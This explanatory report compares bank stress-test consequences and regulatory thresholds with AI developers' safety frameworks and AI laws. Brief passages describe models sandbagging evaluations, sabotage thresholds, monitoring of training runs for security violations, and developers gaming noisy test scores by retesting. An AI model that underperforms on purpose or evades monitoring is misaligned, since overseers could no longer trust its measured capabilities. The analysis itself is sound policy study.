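The PRA's main tool after a test is the PRA buffer, extra capital that it asks a bank to hold if the standard buffers would not cover the bank's losses in a recession. The PRA treats the test result as evidence and sets the amount by judgment. It tells the bank the figure but does not publish it, and banks do not normally disclose it. As with the ECB's guidance, a bank's capital can fall into this buffer without triggering automatic payout limits.

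The Bank changed several parts of its method for the 2025 test. Deloitte concluded that the changes together made the test less severe. The Bank, in a second document also titled *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025), maintained that they were consistent with an unchanged tolerance for risk, and said supervisors would consider their effect when setting PRA buffers. Deloitte and the Bank could both be right if the PRA offset a milder test with larger buffers, but because of the secrecy, only the PRA and the banks know whether it did.

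### What the 2025 UK test led to

The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.5 percent to a low of 11.0 percent, according to Mondaq's *Bank of England published Financial Stability Report*. The 3.5-point drop equaled that of 2022/23 and was well below the 5.2-point drop of 2019. No bank fell below its minimum CET1 or leverage requirement. The low point was 4.8 points above the average minimum and 4.1 points above the hurdle used in 2022/23.

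The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the financial system as a whole, concluded that banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It said most of their margin came from starting the test with more capital than regulators required, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). That margin will shrink if the banks pay out the excess. NatWest's finance chief, Katie Murray, said the result highlighted the strength of a balance sheet that was delivering "strong distributions for shareholders".

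The most visible consequence was that the Bank of England lowered its system-wide benchmark for Tier 1 capital requirements to around 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test* describes this as a result of the test, which probably overstates the link, since the Bank published the test alongside a separate assessment of bank capital requirements. Any effect on a single bank's PRA buffer is private. The Bank now runs a full test only every two years, so the next should come in 2027.

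### The systems compared

| | US formula | EU test of 2014 | ECB guidance | PRA buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual ratio at or below the minimum plus buffers | Projected ratio below 5.5% | Actual ratio below requirements plus guidance | Actual ratio below requirements plus PRA buffer |
| Consequence | Automatic payout limit | Bank must raise the missing capital | Supervisors look into the reasons and may act | Supervisors look into the reasons and may act |
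| Discretion | None in the calculation; the Board designs the scenario and can waive limits | Little over the pass mark | Choice within a band, exceptionally outside it | Size of the whole buffer |
| Publicity | Each bank's result and buffer | Each bank's result and shortfall | Each bank's result, but only average guidance | Each bank's result, but not its buffer |
| Legal force | Binding regulation | Supervisors could enforce it | Recommendation | Expectation |

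The ECB and the PRA can give a doubtful measurement less weight without voting to amend a regulation, and a bank that just crosses a threshold does not face an immediate penalty. But outsiders cannot easily tell careful judgment from leniency. The Federal Reserve had to vote openly to freeze its buffers in 2026, whereas a supervisor who set a bank's guidance half a point too low would leave no public trace.

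Andrea Enria, who chaired the EBA and later the ECB's supervisory board, wanted supervisors to publish each bank's requirement and guidance together with its test results. Supervisors would still have used their judgment, but without most of the secrecy. He argued that investors otherwise got the test results first and the supervisors' response later, if at all. Without publication, he said, the new approach would be "a step back", as GlobalCapital's *Enria is right* reported.

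### Do banks treat guidance as binding?

The evidence is thin, but some banks at least plan around their guidance. The Lithuanian lender Artea bankas (2025) announced that its guidance would stay at 1.75 percent, and that the ECB recommended including it in capital planning and risk management. The bank called this a "non-binding Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) requirement", which describes the guidance as both non-binding and a requirement. The ECB's headline average of 11.3 percent also combines guidance with binding requirements, so a reader who sees only that figure could think all of it is compulsory.

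The banks' complaints about the "black box" also suggest that guidance matters to them, since they would have little reason to object to a number they felt free to ignore. Investors may add to the pressure. Disclosure is optional and perhaps discouraged, according to GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2*, but a bank that does not disclose its figure risks speculation about it.

Capital ratios cannot show whether banks take their guidance seriously. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) reports that banks under ECB supervision had an average CET1 ratio of 16.1 percent in mid-2025, compared with requirements and guidance of 11.2 percent for 2026. With nearly five percentage points to spare, the average bank would meet its guidance even if it did not take the guidance seriously. Better evidence would come from banks that had fallen close to their guidance and had to choose between cutting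 a dividend and dropping below it. Because most guidance is private, outsiders can rarely identify those banks, let alone see what they chose.

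## How do firms behave near a regulatory threshold?

Outsiders can seldom see how a bank behaves near a private threshold such as the ECB's guidance. Where the measure and the threshold are both public, researchers can count the firms that stay just below the threshold. They have done this for bank size and for the scores that set the surcharge for systemic importance. The method comes from research on income tax, which also has the clearest results.

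### Notches and kinks

Suppose a country taxes incomes at 10 percent up to 100,000 and at 12 percent beyond that. If the 12 percent applies only to the part above 100,000, a person who earns 101,000 keeps 90,880, which is 880 more than someone who earns 100,000. Economists call this a kink, because the tax rate on additional income changes at the line but the total tax does not jump. If the 12 percent applies to the whole income once it passes 100,000, the person who earns 101,000 keeps 88,880, which is 1,120 less than someone who earns 100,000. Economists call this a notch, because the total tax jumps at the line.

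Nobody should choose an income just above a notch, because they would work more and take home less. The width of this range is the extra tax at the line divided by the share a person keeps of each further unit earned. Here that is 2,000 ÷ 0.88, so take-home pay does not get back to 90,000 until income reaches about 102,270. The notch also affects people who would earn more than this. Someone who would have earned 104,000 under a flat 10 percent tax now keeps 91,520, only 1,520 more than by stopping at the line, and may decide that the extra work is not worth it. A notch should therefore produce a cluster of people at or just under the line, which economists call bunching, and a gap above it. Everyone in the cluster would otherwise have earned more than the threshold, since a notch does not change the incentives of someone earning 80,000.

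Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, looked for this pattern in the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Pakistan's tax schedule had many brackets, and each applied its own rate to a person's whole income, so the total tax owed jumped at every bracket edge, creating a notch. Self-employed people bunched sharply just below every notch, and unusually few had incomes just above one. Wage earners did the same in smaller numbers.

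Many people did not respond at all. About 90 percent of the wage earners in the range that nobody should choose stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Some did not know the rules or were not paying attention, and others could not easily change what they earned. Kleven and Waseem used these shares to estimate that, without such obstacles, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed. They also found that the same taxpayers were not very sensitive to tax rates. For the self-employed, a 10 percent increase in the share of each extra rupee they kept would have raised earnings by only 1 to 3 percent. A notch can therefore change the behavior of people who would barely react to an ordinary change in rates.

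The best evidence that the notches caused the bunching comes from a 2008 reform in Pakistan, which let wage earners choose between the old schedule and an alternative with kinks. For anyone minimizing tax, this replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small to be statistically significant.

That result does not prove that kinks have no effect. People gain little by adjusting to a kink, so many may not notice it or may not bother. Experienced filers were less likely to end up in the range that nobody should choose, and a bank with a department of regulatory lawyers is presumably even more alert. Firms will therefore probably respond more fully than Pakistani taxpayers did to notches, and perhaps to kinks as well.

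People can also get under a threshold without changing what they do. Kleven and Waseem estimated that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in pay, and the other third was probably a change in reporting. The tax code applied the much lower wage-earner rates to people who got less than half of their income from self-employment, and many taxpayers reported a share just under half.

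### A test score near a line

The same reasoning applies when the measure is an uncertain test result. Suppose a law requires $100 million of safeguards for any AI model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous capability. Measured scores are normally distributed around the model's true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds fall within 2 points of it.

A model with a true score of 49 has about a 31 percent chance of scoring 50 or more, so its developer's expected cost is $31 million. Lowering the true score to 46 reduces the chance to about 2 percent and the expected cost by about $29 million. The same three-point reduction from a true score of 40 would save less than $30.

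If the cost instead rises by $2 million per point from 25 to 75, it also reaches $100 million, and a three-point reduction saves $6 million anywhere in that range. A compromise would be to impose the $100 million in five steps of $20 million, at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 points.

| True score, before and after a three-point cut | Chance of reaching 50, before and after | Saving, one threshold | Saving, five steps | Saving, continuous rise |
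|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 37 | 0% to 0% | almost nothing | $8.7 million | $6 million |
| 46 to 43 | 2% to 0% | $2.3 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |
| 49 to 46 | 31% to 2% | $28.6 million | $5.7 million | $6 million |
| 51.5 to 48.5 | 77% to 23% | $54.7 million | $10.9 million | $6 million |
| 55 to 52 | 99% to 84% | $15.2 million | $3.2 million | $6 million |
| 60 to 57 | 100% to 100% | $0.02 million | $8.7 million | $6 million |

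A single threshold at 50 gives the strongest incentive to developers whose models score slightly above it. A developer whose model scores 60 has no reason to make it safer unless it can lower the score by ten points. Concentrating effort near the line is useful if harm jumps at 50, because the threshold gives developers there an incentive up to nine times as strong as the continuous rule does. If harm rises steadily with the score, the threshold puts the effort in the wrong place.

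Under all three rules, a developer benefits from a lower measured score, however it obtains one. It might remove dangerous knowledge from the model, as lawmakers intended, or it might run the test twice and report the lower result. For a model with a true score of 49, the chance that both runs reach 50 is under 10 percent, so running the test twice saves $21 million under the single threshold without making the model safer. Under the continuous rule, it saves about $2.3 million.

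A more accurate test does not remove the problem. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 2, a developer whose model had a true score of 51 would save $98 million by lowering that score three points, because the model would go from almost certainly crossing the threshold to almost certainly staying under it. Greater accuracy makes firms less likely to cross the threshold by chance, but it also lets them aim more precisely for a score just below it.

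### Banks below a size line

Many American banking rules apply only to banks above a certain size. A single cutoff is objective and transparent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes, but it can create cliff effects. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion of total assets. Banks above $50 billion faced stricter capital and liquidity rules and supervisory stress tests, and had to plan for their own failure. In 2016, the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, cited anecdotes of banks staying just below the higher thresholds.

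In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) used an event study, a method that usually infers investors' expectations from share prices. They concluded that investors expected higher net costs for banks above the thresholds. They also found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets, risk-weighted assets and loans more slowly than other banks, and charged higher interest on commercial loans. Their explanation for the higher rates is that a bank with little room left to grow wants its remaining growth to be as profitable as possible. Higher rates could also reflect riskier borrowers, so the slower growth is stronger evidence that banks try to stay below the threshold.

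Banks also seem to avoid being just above a threshold. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* examines the $10 billion threshold in the years after lawmakers announced it. Banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. This fits the theory, since a bank that must pay the fixed cost of being large has reason to become much larger. The slowdown is stronger evidence of the threshold's effect than the acceleration, because any bank that grows by acquisition grows in jumps.

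Better evidence comes from a change in the thresholds. From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with a graduated system that added requirements at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) uses quarterly data from 2016 to 2023 to compare bank sizes before and after the change.

| Threshold | What changed in 2020 | Bunching just below it afterwards | Banks growing across it |
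|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Regulators removed it | Less than before | Upward crossings roughly doubled |
| $100 billion | Supervisory stress tests and liquidity rules now begin here | Clearly more | Four before, five after |
| $250 billion | Stress tests become annual and other rules tighten | Somewhat more | Two before, four after |

Before the change, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below the $50 billion line. That share then fell, much as bunching in Pakistan ended when the notches were removed. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but after 2019 many more of them were around $90 billion.

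The graduated system therefore moved the bunching to its first threshold, $100 billion. The Cleveland Fed attributes the weaker effect at $250 billion to a smaller change in requirements, since a bank that passes $100 billion faces whole new categories of rules, while a bank that passes $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of rules it already follows. Another possible reason is that some capital and liquidity rules began at $250 billion even before 2020, so banks may already have been avoiding that threshold in the earlier data.

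The sample is too small to measure the effect precisely. The figures count each bank once a quarter, so a bank that stayed at $90 billion for all four years would appear 16 times in the later data. Some banks would have crossed thresholds anyway, because government payments to households during the pandemic flowed into bank deposits and inflation raised the dollar value of assets. Those forces do not easily explain why bunching fell at one threshold and rose at another. The researchers did not analyze the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it.

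The cost that banks avoid by staying below a threshold may be modest. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), whose estimate the Cleveland Fed reports, inferred this cost from the amount of bunching. They estimated that a bank just above $50 billion paid about $4 million a year to comply with Dodd-Frank, of which only $1 million came from the $50 billion threshold. A bank of that size that earns 1 percent on its assets makes $500 million a year. But even a small cost can hold a bank back for a while if it is already close to the size it would have chosen anyway, because it loses little by stopping slightly short. The small estimate is also consistent with several banks having grown past the newer thresholds.

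AI developers may behave the same way near size thresholds in AI law. Bommasani and colleagues mention computing cost and number of users as possible ways to decide which developers a law covers, and a company can plan both in advance, as a bank can plan its assets.

### The December score

The surcharge for systemic importance has given large banks a reason to stay just below a threshold every year. Banks calculate one score with the international method and another with a US method. The scores combine indicators such as size, derivatives contracts, and lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. Each bank must meet the larger of the two resulting surcharges. Under the US method, the surcharge rises by 0.5 percentage points with each 100-point band of scores. For the example bank with $800 billion of risk-weighted assets, going from 329 points to 330 raises the requirement by $4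 billion, while going from 330 to 429 adds nothing.

Nine of the indicators are measured only on December 31. A bank with a score of 335 in late December can therefore avoid $4 billion of required capital by lowering its score by six points for a few days, a practice analysts call window dressing.

A bank could most easily lower its systemic importance score at year-end by letting short-term contracts lapse. The ECB (2023) found that large euro area banks' outstanding repos, which are short loans secured by bonds or other securities, fall strongly at year-end. It also noted that the steps between surcharge bands can motivate banks to reduce their scores. *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (Behn, Parisi and colleagues, 2018) found that systemically important banks, and others that must report their scores, lowered those scores at year-end, both in absolute terms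 and relative to other banks. Most of the reduction came from capital market activities.

A year-end dip has other possible causes. Trading slows over the holidays, and customers and other banks are closing their books too. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of the surcharge in three ways:

- **Comparing banks with and without a surcharge at stake.** Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a Bundesbank paper on a global sample, found that systemically important banks cut the exposures that count towards the score by roughly twice as much as other banks. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found in 2020 that American systemically important banks reduced their derivatives more at year-end than other firms did.
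- **Checking whether the cut lasts.** Pliszka and Schlam found that the banks reversed it early in the new year.
- **Checking whether the banks with most to gain cut most.** Pliszka and Schlam found the strongest pattern among banks near the edge of a band or with high surcharges. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found stronger effects among banks with higher incentives and with balance sheets that are easier to adjust.

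The first comparison gives a rough estimate of how much of the dip is unrelated to the surcharge. If ordinary banks cut about half as much as systemically important banks, then about half of the larger cut may be normal for December. The estimate is rough because the largest banks trade more and might have a deeper seasonal dip even without a surcharge. The pattern near band edges is the most convincing evidence of a surcharge effect, since the holiday slowdown does not depend on whether a bank's score is 335 or 380.

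The Financial Services Forum, whose members are the American systemically important banks, disputes the charge of window dressing. Its paper *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no "clear, compelling, and incontrovertible case" that these banks do this systematically. The Forum was responding partly to a staff paper for the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. That paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Wells, 2024), claimed causal evidence of the practice. The Forum is right that some economic forces affect all banks at year-end. But "incontrovertible" is a very high standard, and the Forum's data begin three years after the Federal Reserve adopted the surcharge, so they cannot show how the same banks behaved without one.

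The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) notes that scores under the American method tend to cluster close to the top of a band, especially at year-end. Some of this clustering may be what the Board wanted, since a bank that does less risky business all year to stay in a lower band becomes less dangerous to the financial system. But if a bank cuts back only in the last week of December, it remains as dangerous as before, and its surcharge understates its importance for a whole year. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) add that this practice can put banks in the wrong order of importance, and that markets may work less well if large banks all withdraw services at the same time.

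### Narrower bands

In March 2026, the Board proposed to shrink both the notch and the opportunity to avoid it. The proposal would narrow the bands in the American method from 100 points to 20 and reduce the surcharge steps from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. The table shows the effect on the example bank.

| Score | Surcharge now | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
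| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Cost to the example bank of going from 329 to 330 | $4 billion | $0.8 billion |

The Board had chosen wide bands in 2015 so that a modest change in a bank's business would usually not affect its surcharge. This kept the requirement stable for most banks but created a large jump for those near a threshold. Under the proposal, every bank would be within 20 points of a lower surcharge band, so more banks would have some reason to reduce their scores in December, though each would gain much less.

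The second part of the proposal addresses the trimming by having systemically important banks report daily averages over the year for the indicators they can adjust most easily, such as derivatives and trading securities, and monthly averages for others, such as hard-to-value assets. Suppose the bank with 335 points cuts its score by six points for the last ten of 250 business days. If every indicator counted as a daily average, its score for the year would fall by about a quarter of a point. To get under 330, it would have to shrink for the whole year, which is what the surcharge is meant to encourage.

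The international method would keep its 100-point bands because the Board wants to remain consistent with other countries. A bank whose surcharge comes from that method would still face a jump in the surcharge at the edge of each band, although averaging would make it harder to drop into a lower band.

Other parts of the package would lower requirements. The proposal would reduce most of the weights in the American method by a factor of 1.2, index them to economic growth, and count short-term funding for less. The average surcharge would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). The narrower bands don't cause that decrease, because the Board designed them to leave the surcharge unchanged in the middle of each old band. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Financial Services Forum, 2026), Campbell,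 Flowers and colleagues argue that the reduction is too small, because economic growth has pushed up scores for years without making the banks more systemically important. Whether or not regulators accept that argument about the surcharge's level, they can still prefer small steps to large ones.

The proposal was not yet final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee that she expected the Board to finish it soon but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) and Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*.

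The Federal Reserve is preparing to adjust its fixed-dollar size thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Bowman has also questioned whether the $10 billion threshold still suits banks with simple businesses. Indexing would stop inflation from pushing banks over a threshold when they had not grown in real terms, but requirements would still jump at the higher threshold.

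### The first step into a buffer

The limits on a bank's payouts tighten in stages as it falls further into its capital buffer, but in practice a bank may treat the top of the buffer as a minimum it must never fall below.

The reason is the first stage of the payout limits, where even the smallest shortfall cuts the example bank's payouts to shareholders by $1 billion a quarter. Its managers also lose some control over bonuses, and investors learn that the bank's payouts are limited, which could hurt more than the limit itself.

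A cautious bank will therefore hold extra capital, and the amount depends on how uncertain its future ratio and requirement are. Suppose its ratio a year from now differs from its plan with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. To keep the chance of entering the buffer at about 2 percent, it needs a margin of two standard deviations, or 1 point, which is $8 billion for the example bank. If the requirement also varies from year to year, independently and with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the margin rises to about 1.6 points, or $12.5 billion. This is why the Board expected steadier requirements to let banks hold less capital.

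If losses in a recession reduce the bank's ratio to 10.6 percent, still just above the threshold, the bank would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about $56 billion to get back to its preferred 11.4 percent without new capital. It would do this largely by lending less. The buffer is meant to let the bank absorb losses and keep lending. If the bank will not use it, the buffer works as a higher minimum, and borrowers lose credit when they most need it.

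The pandemic is poor evidence on whether banks are reluctant to use their buffers, because few large banks had to choose between using the buffer and cutting loans. Large US banks stayed well above their requirements throughout, which could reflect that reluctance or a short recession with generous government support. Support for households and firms reduced the losses banks might otherwise have suffered, and the Federal Reserve's restrictions on buybacks and dividends kept capital in the banks.

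Banks may hold more capital than the rules require because of strong profits, demands from investors and rating agencies, or planned acquisitions, so spare capital does not prove that they fear falling below the requirement. A better test is to compare banks close to their requirement with similar banks further above it, in the same months and with similar borrowers. If the banks closer to their requirement lent less, the most likely cause would be fear of dipping into the buffer.

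A regulator could soften the first step by starting the limit at 100 percent of profit and lowering it evenly to zero at the bottom of the buffer. At 10.0 percent, the example bank has 93 percent of its buffer left, so it could pay out $2.3 billion instead of $1.5 billion. That would turn the notch into something close to a kink, though the bank would rebuild its capital more slowly. The limit would still be public, and as long as investors treat any payout limit as a sign of trouble, a bank will try to stay out of the buffer.

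## What do AI evaluation results oblige developers to do today?

A bank's size determines whether it must take the Federal Reserve's stress test, and the result normally determines how much capital it must hold. In AI, legislators have mostly used size, measured by the computing power that went into a model or the developer's revenue, to decide which companies have duties. But the companies have written most of the rules about what follows from a bad test result, in their own frontier safety frameworks. Some laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they have published, which indirectly gives test results some legal force.

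### Anthropic promises safeguards more often than delay

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. The policy sets four capability thresholds and, for each, states what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
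|---|---|---|
| The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or better ones, including filters on dangerous answers and security against theft | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model could replace the rare experts a well-funded team needs to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
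| The model has enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the model's abilities and behavior, and on how the company monitors it | Show that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
| The model could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the model's behavior, and publish reports that outsiders review | Show that neither hostile states nor the company's own insiders could misuse the model, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

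Anthropic refuses to commit unconditionally to the right-hand column. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Banks face a milder version of this problem, because the first to cut its dividend looks weak. The Federal Reserve could solve it by applying the same payout limits to every large bank, but no AI developer can impose limits on its competitors.

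No fixed score triggers any of the responses. In 2024 Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a written case that a model is far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In the current version of its policy, the company acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

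Anthropic comes closest to setting a number in its threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress runs at twice both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, so a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 81.

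The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown. For example, if a shortage of chips halved the normal pace of progress and AI research assistants restored it, AI would be doing a great deal of the work, but the pace could be expected to hold steady instead of accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has to apply this definition to itself.

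The policy commits Anthropic to delaying work in only two situations. Both involve a model at the automated-research threshold, and in both, what Anthropic must do depends on its rivals.

| Rivals' position | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
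| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs |
| A rival is close behind and cannot show this, or the evidence is unclear | None to delay |

The third situation is where a pause would be most expensive, and a developer will often know too little about its rivals to rule that situation out. If a model crossed either weapons threshold, Anthropic would have to maintain or extend its protections, but no clause commits the company to stop if those protections prove too weak. In its notes on the April revision, Anthropic (2026) stressed that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is useful but does not oblige it to do so.

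Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must also approve. The board can amend the policy in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, several with only small changes.

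Evaluation results have their most definite effects on disclosure. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses risks of sabotage or automated research far beyond those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public risk report omits information that an outside researcher would need, at least one independent reviewer must see a fuller version. Anthropic will ask the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days.

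Anthropic has added plans and duties since July. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 6 it had finished building an automated system to find ways around its own filters, a step it had planned for January 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that a policy on the speed of research is due next. On November 30, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait starts when training ends, even if no test result is alarming.

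### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a rule with steps. It tracks three capabilities and defines two levels for each. A model at the High level significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

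In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

| Capability | High requires | Critical requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
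| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before large-scale internal use | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same halt |

A High rating therefore delays a release until safeguards are ready, except in the third row. If a model gave every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, OpenAI would have to guard it better against theft but could release it without meeting any further conditions in that category.

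The test has two stages. OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. If a model stays below all of them, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical. If a model crosses one, the group can declare the capability level reached or order a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or testing by outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. Crossing a threshold obliges OpenAI to examine the model more closely, whereas a bank whose projected losses rise by a tenth of a point gets a higher capital requirement without further discussion.

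OpenAI also treats any single measurement as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI cannot find a test that overcomes this, it is supposed to use a cautious upper estimate. Bank supervisors do not have an equivalent problem, because a loan portfolio cannot change its behavior in response to a test.

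The halt at Critical is the strictest consequence in any of the three companies' frameworks. But it lasts only until OpenAI specifies the missing safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when the halt ends. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, observed that the responses to Critical were still unspecified. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, when a model called Astra was possibly at that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as yet to come.

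Two weeks later, in an announcement about that one model, the company set out the safeguards it would require. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity. In practice the designation now leads to stronger safeguards and narrower access. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI gave a second Critical model only to a small group of vetted customers who do authorized security work.

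The Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are substantive, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. A comparable rule would let a bank shrink its capital buffer after showing that another bank held less capital.

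Since August, OpenAI has introduced duties that depend less on a threshold. It now requires automated monitoring of all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause that activity, while other work continues. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

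OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, adds a safety review when a model moves from research to employee use, and another when it moves from there to outside customers. Reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will get. Every model is reviewed, whatever its scores. The post is less definite than the 2025 table about which review findings would stop a model, and says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

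The two companies also set different thresholds for runaway AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI has two definitions of Critical self-improvement. The first requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, and the second is an AI research scientist better than any human. A threefold acceleration caused by AI could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's first definition, although the second might apply earlier. Neither company has explained why its multiple marks the point of danger, and it may be too early for anyone to know.

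### Google DeepMind's review before launch

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Before launching a model that reaches one, the company conducts a safety case review, a detailed analysis meant to show that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Reaching a threshold therefore places a condition on the model's use, similar to OpenAI's at its High threshold, and the company's own governance bodies judge whether the model has met it.

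The laboratory uses early-warning evaluations and says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. In principle, this second set of levels allows a lighter response to a lesser danger, much as tiered rules do for banks.

### Laws that count size

The EU's AI Act places its strongest duties for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that comparison is difficult, Article 51 presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

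The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. A provider can argue that its model is an exception despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model that it considers equally capable. Evidence can move a model across the line in either direction, which softens the cliff effect at 10²⁵ operations. By contrast, a bank just above $100 billion in assets cannot avoid stress tests by arguing that it is unusually safe.

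California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which takes about four months on the same 10,000 chips. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

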